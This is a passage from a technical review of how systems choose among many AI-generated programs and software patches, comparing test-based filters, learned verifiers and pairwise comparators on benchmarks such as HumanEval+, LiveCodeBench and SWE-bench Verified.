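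No candidate passes all five tests, so a strict filter would leave nothing. The first five candidates each pass four tests, so counting passed tests leaves them tied. CodeT breaks the tie by multiplying the number of candidates in each group by the number of tests they pass. The correct group scores 3 × 4 = 12, the every-fourth-year group 2 × 4 = 8 and candidate 6 1 × 3 = 3, so CodeT submits a correct program despite the faulty test.

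Now suppose that candidates 2 and 3 also forget the century rule.

| Years accepted | Tests passed | Candidates, first pool | Score | Candidates, second pool | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leap years (correct) | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Every fourth year | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Every fourth year except centuries | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The wrong group wins easily. The faulty test helps it, probably because the same model wrote both the test and the programs. But the wrong group would still win if the test were corrected. The correct program would pass all five tests and score 1 × 5 = 5, while the four wrong programs would pass three and score 4 × 3 = 12. With the corrected tests, a filter would choose the correct program, because it is the only candidate that passes them all.

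Group size is therefore useful when the tests are unreliable, but it can also override correct tests. Results from To and colleagues show how much test quality varies. For Codex002, ranking groups only by the number of generated tests passed raised accuracy from 37.1% for a random candidate to 58.4%, and CodeT, which uses both tests and group size, reached 65.8%. For WizardCoder-15B, ranking by tests alone gave 43.1%, slightly below the 45.2% of random choice, while group size alone gave 56.4% and CodeT gave 58.6%.

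CodeT also groups programs more loosely than MBR-Exec does. If two programs fail the same test with different wrong answers, CodeT keeps them together, while MBR-Exec separates them. To and colleagues point out that programs in such a group can behave quite differently, so the group's size overstates how much its programs agree.

The method takes a lot of compute. To and colleagues drew 100 sets of tests per problem. If each set held five tests, testing 100 candidates would take 50,000 runs per problem, compared with 300 for three visible tests. A system can run far fewer tests if they are good enough, which is one reason to train a model specifically to write them.

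### Learned verifiers

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge candidates, either by writing tests for them or by scoring them directly. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to write tests. Training rewarded tests that ran, passed on a known correct program and exercised many of its branches, with larger rewards for more complex programs. At selection time, the model writes several test suites, and the system submits the candidate that passes the most.

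Shi, Guo and colleagues used up to 100 candidates per HumanEval+ problem from Llama3-8B. A single candidate was correct 53.4% of the time. Selecting with CodeT raised accuracy to 65.2%, and selecting with CVeDRL, which uses tests from a specially trained small model, raised it to 72.1%. Tests from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well, at 72.0%, while tests from the small model before that training gave only 55.8%. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy was 11.7% for a single candidate, 12.6% with CodeT and 16.8% with CVeDRL. The paper doesn't report coverage, so we can't tell how much of the available improvement CVeDRL captured.

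The paper also derives a condition for a generated test to be useful. Let p be the probability that a correct program passes the test, and c the probability that the test reaches the fault in a wrong one. Shi, Guo and colleagues assume that a test catches a wrong program only if it reaches the fault and its expected output is right, so a wrong program passes with probability 1 − pc. Passing then counts in a program's favour if p > 1 − pc, or

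$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

They use measured branch coverage for c. At 97% coverage, the test would have to pass correct programs at least 51% of the time.

This condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes that a wrong program passes whenever the expected output is wrong. In practice, a wrong expected output usually fails wrong programs too, unless they make the same mistake. Selection only needs correct programs to pass more often than wrong ones. Consistent with this, only 33% of the tests from CodeRM-8B, an earlier test-writing model, passed in the paper's check of test quality on HumanEval+, yet selection with those tests also reached 72.1%. Branch coverage is an optimistic substitute for c, since a test can run a faulty line without triggering a wrong answer.

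Better tests reduced the number needed. CVeDRL was clearly more accurate than the other test writers at five tests and levelled off at about 10, although the others had caught up by 100. The paper's headline claim of a more than 20-fold speed-up over CodeRM-8B is based on tokens per second relative to model size. Average latency fell by less, from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds per iteration.

A verifier can also score a program without running it. Lyu and colleagues trained their ranker, Top Pass, to place its highest-scoring correct programs above its highest-scoring wrong ones, and left out easy wrong programs to focus training on the top of the list. With 200 candidates from DeepSeek-Coder on CodeContests, Top Pass raised accuracy from 5.2% for a random candidate to 9.7%. A ranker trained to classify programs as right or wrong reached 7.3%. The test set has 165 problems, so the two rankers differ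 by four problems.

Top Pass put a correct program among its top ten for 18.2% of the problems. Coverage at 200 must be at least that high, so the captured share was at most 35%. Visible tests captured a larger share in *DOCE*, although the problems and generators differ. An advantage of a ranker is that it can score code the system cannot run, once many programs have been executed a single time to label its training data.

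Such scores don't necessarily carry over to new problems. Lyu and colleagues trained their ranker on problems from the same dataset as the test problems. In *DOCE*, CodeScore, a general-purpose model trained to predict whether code will run correctly, selected correct programs on HumanEval+ 30.2% of the time, the same rate as random choice.

Combining several verifiers can help if the more reliable ones get more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 reward models and language-model judges on reasoning and mathematics problems. The best and worst verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points in how often they selected a correct answer. Weighting them by reliability beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but finding those weights required correctness labels for all the test answers. Their method, Weaver, instead estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how its verdicts agree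 with those of the others. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate the combined score kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%. This may not work as well for code, because programs that look almost identical can behave differently.

### Inputs that tell two candidates apart

Most generated tests check easy cases, which don't help to choose between candidates. In the leap-year example, every candidate passed the tests for 2024 and 2023. S*, a selection method from 2025, has a language model write inputs on which two candidates should behave differently. It then runs both programs on these inputs and gives the results to the model, which picks the better program.

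A good input for comparing the full leap-year rule with the every-fourth-year rule would be 2100, for which the first program outputs no and the second yes. Only one program of each kind is compared, so four copies of the same mistake would count no more than one, which removes the advantage that the wrong group had under CodeT. But the model still has to determine that 2100 is not a leap year, and the model in the example wrote a test that treated it as one. Seeing the outputs makes the decision easier, because the model can judge one specific answer instead of searching two whole programs for the fault.

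Comparing every pair among 100 candidates would take 4,950 comparisons. Grouping candidates by their behaviour first reduces the number considerably. The six leap-year programs fall into three groups, so three comparisons are enough.

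## What the curves show for self-contained programs

When the answer to a problem is a single function or a short program, published coverage curves keep rising to thousands of candidates. Selected accuracy also rises at first, but where it levels off depends heavily on the tests available to the selector. With tests supplied with the problem, it can still be rising at 50 candidates and can end within a few points of coverage. When the generator wrote the tests itself, selecting from 500 candidates gave no visible advantage over selecting from 50.

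### Ten submissions from a million programs

The longest curves come from AlphaCode, for which Li and colleagues drew up to a million programs per competition problem. Contestants may try again after a wrong submission, with a penalty, so Li and colleagues let the system submit ten programs and reported 10@k, the share of problems that at least one of the ten solves. This is more lenient than selected accuracy, since the correct program can be any of the ten.

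AlphaCode first discards every program that fails the example tests in the problem statement. This removes more than 99% of the pool, but on an average problem it still leaves thousands of programs out of a million. The simpler version submits ten of the remaining programs at random. The fuller version groups them by behaviour and submits one from each group, starting with the largest. The table gives 10@k on the validation problems of CodeContests for generators with 1 billion and 41 billion parameters.

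| Generator and selection | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 100,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, example tests | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion, example tests and grouping | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| 41 billion, example tests | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, example tests and grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

In every row, the last tenfold increase in samples adds the least, between 2.4 and 4.3 points. Li and colleagues also plot pass@k, which rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase, while 10@k rises slightly more slowly at the largest budgets. Ten programs picked at random from the unfiltered pool give a flat line, because a larger pool doesn't contain a larger share of correct programs.

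For the smaller generator, grouping added nothing at 1,000 candidates and 4.2 points at a million, so a better selector helped more in a larger pool. For the larger generator, grouping added between 2.3 and 4.1 points at every budget, without the same trend.

Even with grouping, the plots show a large gap between 10@k and pass@k. With a million candidates, the 41-billion-parameter model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 92.3% of the problems, while ten submissions from the filtered pool solved 31.8%. Pass@k lies between those figures, because a correct program normally passes the examples too.

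Simulated entries in ten Codeforces contests give more direct evidence that correct programs were outside the top ten. When Li and colleagues removed the limit on submissions, AlphaCode kept solving problems, though at a slower rate. Its average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. Its average ranking, after penalties for wrong attempts, improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8% of participants.

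### A plateau measured on mathematics

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured coverage on code, but their often-cited finding that selection stops improving while coverage continues to rise comes from mathematics.

On the code side, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one candidate to 7.1% with 10,000. Many of the paper's coverage curves, across several kinds of task, roughly follow the formula

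$$\text{coverage at } k \approx \exp(a\,k^{-b})$$

where a is negative and b is positive. Each tenfold increase in k divides the logarithm of coverage by the same number. If b is 0.3, that number is about 2, which amounts to taking the square root of coverage, so 10% becomes 32% and then 56%. The formula approaches 100% for any positive b, so it is a description of the measured range and no guarantee beyond it. None of the models in the Pythia family solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

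Brown and colleagues used the hidden tests as the verifier for code, so their code results have no separate selection curve to compare with coverage. For mathematics, where they had no automatic checker, they compared selecting answers by majority vote, by highest reward model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of hard word problems. As the number of answers per problem grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 79.8% to 95.3% (about twenty problems), while selected accuracy rose from 38.7% to 39.8% (one or two problems). The selection gap grew from 41.1 to 55.5 points.

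A majority vote is bound to stall in this way. If the right answer turns up in 1% of samples and a wrong one in 30%, drawing more samples only makes the wrong one more certain to win. A test filter for code doesn't have this limitation, because it can find a correct program that appears once in 10,000 candidates, provided that the tests reject the other 9,999. The mathematics result is therefore a reason to measure selection on code directly, not a substitute for doing so.

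Faulty tests can also inflate coverage on CodeContests at large budgets. Brown and colleagues ran the hidden tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one solution failed on 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions. Where the tests accept only one of several valid outputs, a generator that draws thousands of programs will sometimes produce the accepted one by luck, which raises coverage. A selector cannot tell which valid output the tests accept, so part of the gap on such problems reflects faulty grading.

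### Tests that come with the problem

Galanti and colleagues report selected accuracy at several budgets from one pool of 50 candidates per problem. In the table below, the generator is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the selector uses the visible tests first and average log-probability second. The gap and captured share are calculated from the other columns.

| Benchmark | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 50 | Coverage at 50 | Gap at 50 (points) | Captured share |
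|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 51% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.5% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.4% | 24.2% | 27.7% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 3.4 | 84% |
| BigCodeBench | 48.0% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 9.1 | 69% |

On MBPP+, the accuracy of the selected program had nearly stopped improving by 8 candidates, while on LiveCodeBench it rose another 6 points between 8 and 50. Part of the reason is that LiveCodeBench problems more often had no candidate that passed the visible tests. This was true of 77.8% of the problems with one candidate each, 55.4% with 8, and 38.9% with 50. So between 8 and 50 candidates, about one problem in six got its first program that passed. On MBPP+, the share of problems with no passing candidate was already down to 6.0% at 8 candidates and fell only to 4.2% at 50, so later candidates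 mostly competed with programs that had also passed the visible tests.

The gap on HumanEval+ is small, about three problems out of 164, partly because the selector had many visible tests. It could run all the original HumanEval tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, and few people asking for a short function have that many. LiveCodeBench is closer to normal use because its visible tests are the public examples. The selector picked a correct program for most of the LiveCodeBench problems the generator could solve, but the generator produced no correct program for 63% of the problems.

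Galanti and colleagues also compared two variants of a stronger generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on LiveCodeBench. The Instruct variant answers directly, and the Thinking variant writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Both used the same selector and public tests. Coverage in this table is the selected accuracy at 50 samples plus the reported gap.

| Variant | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 50 | Coverage at 50 | Gap at 50 (points) | Captured share |
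|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 43.8% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 65.1% | 12.5 | 41% |
| Thinking | 51.7% | 62.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 3.4 | 79% |

The two variants had nearly the same coverage, but selection worked much better on the Thinking variant's programs. For the Instruct variant, selection had stopped improving by 8 candidates. Galanti and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how well the visible tests can identify correct programs. The most likely mechanism is that fewer wrong programs pass those tests. Another possibility is that the Thinking variant solves a given problem more often, so whichever accepted program the tie-break picks is more likely to be correct. The accuracy figures alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Generating 50 candidates also took about 6.5 times as long with the Thinking variant.

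The gap can therefore be small on code, at least up to 50 candidates, when the visible tests are good or the generator's wrong programs are easy to catch. These results are weak evidence about pools of thousands, where even a test that rarely accepts a wrong program has many more chances to do so.

### Five hundred candidates and tests from the same model

Galanti and colleagues also drew up to 500 candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and selected among them with CodeT, which scores each candidate by how many model-written tests it passes and how many candidates pass the same tests. The same model wrote the tests. The table compares these results with those for 50 candidates. Coverage at 500 is CodeT's accuracy plus the gaps the paper reports above it.

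| Benchmark | CodeT, k = 50 | CodeT, k = 500 | Coverage, k = 50 | Coverage, k = 500 | Gap at 500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 77.5% | 87.3% | 90.7% | 13.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 9.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0% | 26.3% | 37.1% | 42.9% | 16.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 56.2% | 54.7% | 76.9% | 80.3% | 25.6 |

The results for 50 and 500 candidates come from separately generated pools, and the larger study used its own set of tasks, so each row can't safely be read as a curve on which coverage rises while selection accuracy stays flat or falls. On LiveCodeBench, even the two figures for k = 50 come from different pools. CodeT's largest drop is 1.7 points, and pass@1 can differ by about that much between runs of this model, so there is no good evidence that selection got worse. The rise in coverage on HumanEval+ is only about two problems.

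The gaps at 500 candidates, about 10 to 26 points, are more reliable because CodeT and coverage were measured on the same candidates. The comparison with k = 50 also suggests that CodeT is unlikely to have benefited much from the extra candidates. If it had gained as much from them as selection with visible tests gained on LiveCodeBench between 8 and 50 candidates, the improvement would probably have shown on at least one of the four benchmarks.

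Changing the tests made a much clearer difference. On BigCodeBench with 50 candidates, selection with visible tests reached 67.8%, compared with 56.2% for CodeT. The visible tests are part of the benchmark's own test suite, so they are probably better than those most users would have. Even so, a developer would do better to write a few good tests than to pay for ten times as many candidates.

### Three reasons for a wrong submission

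Galanti and colleagues sort the failures at k = 500 by cause. A failure can occur because the pool contains no correct program, because the generated tests can't tell a correct program from a wrong one, or because the selector picks a wrong program even though the tests separate the two. The measurement depends on a hypothetical selector, the signature oracle.

A program's signature is its list of passes and failures on the generated tests. The signature oracle chooses the signature that offers the best chance of a correct program, but it can't distinguish between programs that share that signature. Its accuracy is therefore a ceiling for any selector that uses only the outcomes of those tests.

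Suppose the task is to count the words in a sentence. The model writes eight programs and three tests, but one of the tests wrongly expects a nonzero count for an empty sentence.

| Program | Copies | "red": 1 | "red green": 2 | Empty sentence: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| Returns 0 for an empty sentence but miscounts double spaces | 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| Counts the spaces and adds 1 | 4 | pass | pass | pass |

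The first two kinds of program have the same signature, so CodeT treats them as one group of four that passes two tests and scores 4 × 2 = 8. The last kind scores 4 × 3 = 12, so CodeT submits a program of that kind, which is wrong. The signature oracle would choose the other group, draw one of its four programs at random, and succeed 75% of the time. A perfect selector would always succeed. Of the 100 percentage points lost on this problem, 75 are due to the selector's choice of group and 25 to tests that never include a double space.

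Correct programs usually share a signature, because they give the same output on any valid input. The signature oracle's success on a problem depends on how many wrong programs share that signature. Drawing 500 programs in the same proportions would leave the oracle's chance of success at 75%, while adding one test with a double space would raise it to 100%.

The table divides all the problems at k = 500 by outcome. Rounding leaves one row slightly short of 100%.

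| Benchmark | Correct submission | Selector chose the wrong signature | Tests could not separate | No correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, most failures occur because the generator never wrote a correct program, so no selector could have prevented them. On BigCodeBench, tests that could not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones account for nearly three quarters of the selection gap. In the experiment with 50 candidates, the model wrote usable tests for 99.9% of the BigCodeBench tasks, but those tests did not check the behaviour that mattered.

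Galanti and colleagues checked whether a larger model writes more revealing tests by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing the 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one. CodeT's accuracy changed by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+, and the signature oracle's changed by 1.0 and 0.3. They conclude that the larger model's tests miss the same kinds of behaviour. However, inseparable programs reduce accuracy least on these two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether a larger test writer would help on BigCodeBench.

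A better rule using the same test outcomes could recover at most the 4.3 to 7.7 points lost by choosing the wrong signature. The signature oracle picks its group using the hidden results, and a real selector may have no basis for the same choice. In the word-counting example, the test outcomes give no reason to prefer four programs that pass two tests over four that pass three. Changing the rule has had modest effects in practice. With 50 candidates from the same generator, CodeT beat a simple count of passed tests by 3.4 points on MBPP+ (interval 1.1 to 5.8), but showed no clear difference on HumanEval+.

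A selector that uses other information can do better than the signature oracle. On BigCodeBench, the oracle reached 61.7% with 500 candidates, while selecting with visible tests reached 67.8% with 50. The candidate pools differ, but the 6-point lead is larger than the usual variation between runs.

### False statements in the problem description

Model-written tests can also fail because the programs and the tests share a mistake. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produced such mistakes on purpose by adding a false sentence to the problem description, such as a claim that an input list is already sorted when the hidden tests include unsorted lists. The function to write and the hidden tests stayed the same.

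The paper sampled 64 candidate programs per problem and used a model to write tests from the same problem description. The selector submitted the candidate that passed the largest share of these tests. The paper calls the selection gap Gap@64.

| Benchmark | Generator | Selected, original | Selected, false sentence | Gap, original (points) | Gap, false sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
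| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.1% | 77.0% | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 85.2% | 75.2% | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.8% | 72.0% | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.9% | 63.9% | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini | 86.7% | 73.3% | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.6% | 64.7% | 11.0 | 19.3 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 77.2% | 68.0% | 6.7 | 12.7 |
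| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 74.7% | 68.7% | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.7% | 71.3% | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 80.5% | 72.7% | 10.1 | 13.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 86.4% | 80.3% | 4.8 | 8.2 |

With the original descriptions, the gap was between 4 and 21 points. The false sentence widened it in all eleven cases, by 4.3 points overall, though only four of the eleven increases are statistically significant on their own. The false sentence also lowered the accuracy of the selected program by 8.4 points. About half of this loss therefore came from worse selection, and the other half from pools that no longer contained a correct program.

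The LiveCodeBench figures can't be compared with those of Galanti and colleagues. With one candidate, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solves 52% of the problems in this paper and 16% in theirs, so the two papers must have used very different problems or prompts.

What counts as a mistake is also debatable. A program that relies on a list being sorted follows its description and is wrong only by the standard of the unchanged hidden tests. The experiment is most relevant when a user misdescribes the data and still needs a program that works on it. He and colleagues do not say how common that is.

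One of their examples shows how the failure happens. In a HumanEval problem that supplies two lists of numbers, the false sentence says the lists are sorted. The submitted program looks for the first even number in the second list and assumes every later number is even. None of the generated tests contains a list that breaks this assumption, so the program scores well. The same pool contained a correct program that checks every number.

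The tests changed in the same direction across whole benchmarks. On HumanEval+, 40.6% of the list inputs in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tests were unsorted when the prompt used the original description, compared with 21.8% when it included the false sentence. With a true but irrelevant sentence instead, the figure was 41.8%, so added text alone doesn't explain the drop.

To separate the false sentence's effect on the tests from its effect on the programs, He and colleagues kept the candidate programs written with that sentence in the prompt and removed it only from the test writer's prompt. The share of problems where the pool contained a correct program but a wrong one was submitted fell by 2.9, 7.9 and 4.3 percentage points with three different test writers. The false sentence therefore caused at least some of these wrong selections by affecting the tests.

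More samples of the same kind did little to correct the mistake. On HumanEval+ with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, going from 5 to 30 generated tests left the rate of missed correct programs unchanged, and adding candidates moved the selected program's accuracy from 77.0% to 76.7%. Selecting from the same candidates with a separate robustness check that did not rely on the false sentence raised accuracy to 81.8%, a gain of only seven or eight problems on one benchmark.

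## What the curves show for repository-level fixes

For patches to real software projects, researchers typically draw 3 to 16 candidates per task. The selectors they have tested capture about a quarter to three quarters of the possible gain. With this many candidates, most failures occur because no candidate is correct.

### From programs to patches

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It reads a bug report or feature request, searches the project's files, runs commands, edits code and submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, its commands and their output.

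The main results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes both the hidden tests that failed before the original fix and those that already passed. A selector can run the project's existing tests to check whether a patch breaks old behaviour, but a model usually has to write any tests of the new behaviour.

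Tests are also harder to run on a repository than on a short program, because each project needs its own dependencies. Researchers usually install them in a container, a packaged environment for one version of the project. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-World* that many projects fail to build this way, and that large numbers of containers are a burden to store and manage.

Generating candidates is also expensive. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) spent about $0.90 per task on eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. At that price, drawing 500 attempts per task, as Galanti and colleagues did for short programs, would cost about $56 per task and $28,000 for the whole benchmark.

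Selection can use as many tokens as generation if the selector reads trajectories. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *LatentSift* that 16 attempts by DeepSWE-Preview, an open agent, took about 850,000 tokens per task. The usual selection process took another 1,050,000, mostly because a separate model read every trajectory again. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector reads only the issue and the patches, and accounts for under 3% of all tokens. However, the two papers probably count tokens differently. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report over 15 million tokens for eight attempts, which makes sense if the count includes the text an agent rereads at every step.

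### Captured shares on SWE-bench Verified

The table below covers four kinds of selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues have a language model compare patches in pairs, sometimes after filtering them. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have one model explore the repository and write a checklist, and another grade each patch against it. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, have a model score whole trajectories. Sun and colleagues test two older verifiers that read a trajectory and estimate the probability that it succeeded.

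Sun and colleagues' own selector, a model trained to predict the result of running the hidden tests, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 68.2% with eight candidates. Its prompt contains those tests and the reference fix, neither of which is available for a new issue, so it isn't a selector in the sense used here. The result still shows that coverage was at least 68.2%. Because the two older verifiers chose from the same agent's attempts, this puts an upper limit on their captured share.

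The gaps and captured shares are calculated from the other columns.

| Selector | Generator | k | Pass@1 | Selected accuracy | Coverage | Gap (points) | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, filter and pairs | GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 68.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 2.6 | 75% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, pairs only | GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 3.3 | 69% |
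| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, pairs only | Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 6.9 | 46% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, pairs only | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 9.5 | 58% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, pairs only | Gemma-4-31B | 8 | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 27% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, checklist | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 10.8 | 63% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, checklist | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 11.4 | 56% |
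| Kwok and colleagues, trajectory scores | three models, one attempt each | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.2 | 25% |
| R2E-Gym verifier, tested by Sun and colleagues | SWE-World-32B | 8 | 55.0% | 59.4% | at least 68.2% | at least 8.8 | at most 33% |
| OpenHands verifier, tested by Sun and colleagues | SWE-World-32B | 8 | 55.0% | 59.6% | at least 68.2% | at least 8.6 | at most 35% |

Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a captured share of 78% for their best result because they measure the gain from a separate single run that solved 67.0% of the tasks. The table instead measures the gain from the average of the eight candidates in the pool.

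Kwok and colleagues' pool contained one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Opus alone solved 76.8% of the tasks, and selecting among the three added 1.4 points, or seven tasks. On this benchmark their method recovered only a quarter of the available gain, although they write that it recovers a large portion.

The rows differ in generator, budget and selector, so they don't provide a fair ranking of the selectors. The four pairs-only rows use the same procedure and budget, which makes them easier to compare, but their captured shares still range from 27% to 69%. The captured share therefore depends heavily on the generator's mistakes and how easily a judge can spot them.

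In every row where coverage is known, most failures come from pools without a correct patch. The proportion ranges from 65% for Gemma-4-31B to 89% for GPT-5.4 nano with the filter. Some patches counted as correct may also be incomplete, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that patches can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests while apparently missing the root cause or an edge case.

### Critics and comparators

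The 2.6-point gap for GPT-5.4 nano is the strongest evidence that selection can keep up with coverage on real software. The selector chose an incorrect patch over a correct one on only 13 of the 500 tasks, while 105 tasks had no correct patch among the eight. The selector ran no tests and used GPT-5.4 nano itself to compare the patches, so the result doesn't depend on a stronger judge.

In the first step, a model call acts as a critic and reads the issue and one patch. It traces the reported failure to the responsible code, checks whether the patch changes that code, and judges whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything. Five such calls vote on each patch. In the best setting, the system discards only the patches that receive no positive votes.

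In the second step, a comparator reads the issue and two of the remaining patches. Before choosing, it writes a one-sentence hypothesis about the bug, lists what each patch changes, and judges whether each would fix the failure and whether it would affect unrelated behaviour. If both seem to work, it picks the one with fewer side effects, and it can also declare a tie. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, the system runs each comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the results agree. It then submits the patch with the most wins.

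Most of the improvement comes from the comparator. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' test, comparing all the patches without the filter solved 75.8% of the 500 tasks, and adding the filter raised this to 76.4%, a gain of three tasks. The 76.4% is slightly optimistic because they chose the best filter setting on the same 500 tasks, but every setting they tried reached at least 75.8%. Simple rules did much worse. Choosing the patch most similar to the others gave 70.0%, and choosing the shortest gave 69.4%.

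The method was less successful with Gemma-4-31B, where the comparator scored 61.0% and choosing the shortest patch scored 62.8%. Always submitting the first attempt scored 61.8%, compared with an average of 56.0% across all attempts. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large if the eight attempts were interchangeable, so conditions may have changed between runs. The comparator's captured share would be negative if the first attempt's accuracy were used as the baseline.

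### When correct patches are common but unrecognizable

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that high coverage doesn't imply that a selector can identify a correct candidate. In their construction, exactly one of M possible answers is wrong, and the generator draws each answer with equal probability. The selector is given this information and any number of samples, but it isn't told which answer is wrong.

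Suppose M is 10. A single draw is correct 90% of the time, and two draws include a correct answer 99% of the time. To be useful, a comparator choosing between answers 3 and 7 must pick 7 more than half the time when 3 is wrong, and 3 more than half the time when 7 is wrong. It can't do both, because the samples look the same in either case and so it must behave the same way. If the wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the ten, selected accuracy stays at 90% however many samples the system draws, while coverage approaches 100%.

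The proof rules out a comparator that works whichever answer is wrong, so evidence about which patch is right has to come from somewhere other than the number of candidates. The proof doesn't show that real selectors lack this evidence, since an issue and a repository usually contain some.

If a comparator has some evidence, repeating the comparison can help. Let σ be its edge, so that it prefers a correct patch to a wrong one with probability ½ + σ. If the system takes a majority of r independent votes, where r is odd, then

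$$P(\text{the wrong patch wins}) \le e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

When Qwen3.6-27B compared patches without seeing the repository, it rated 32% of the pairs with one correct and one wrong patch as ties, and picked the correct patch in 56% of the rest. Counting a tie as half right gives an edge of 0.04 over chance. With that edge, the formula requires about 1,400 votes to guarantee an error below 1% on a single pair.

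Even that many votes may not help in practice, because the formula assumes the votes are independent and the comparator has this edge on every such pair. A model that misreads a bug once may well misread it again. With GPT-5.4 nano's patches, one vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2% and fifteen gave 75.9%, so adding votes beyond about three brought no further gain.

### What the selector can see

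Giving the comparator access to the repository helped more than adding votes. On a fixed pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, access raised the edge from 0.04 to 0.09 and selected accuracy from 67.0% to 69.6%, a gain of 13 tasks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues say this raised the captured share from 24% to 40%. Those shares imply a pass@1 of about 63%, but the paper elsewhere reports 66.4% for a Qwen3.6-27B pool with the same coverage. With a pass@1 of 66.4%, the shares would be 5% and 25%, though the gain would still be 13 tasks.

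Repository access also improved Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote specific requirements, such as which class a fix should change. GPT-5 then marked each requirement as met or not, and the system submitted the patch with the highest weighted score. When Sonnet wrote the checklist from the issue alone, selected accuracy fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder's.

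The other selectors in the same experiment did less well.

| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Captured share | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Direct judgment by GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
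| Checklist by Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |

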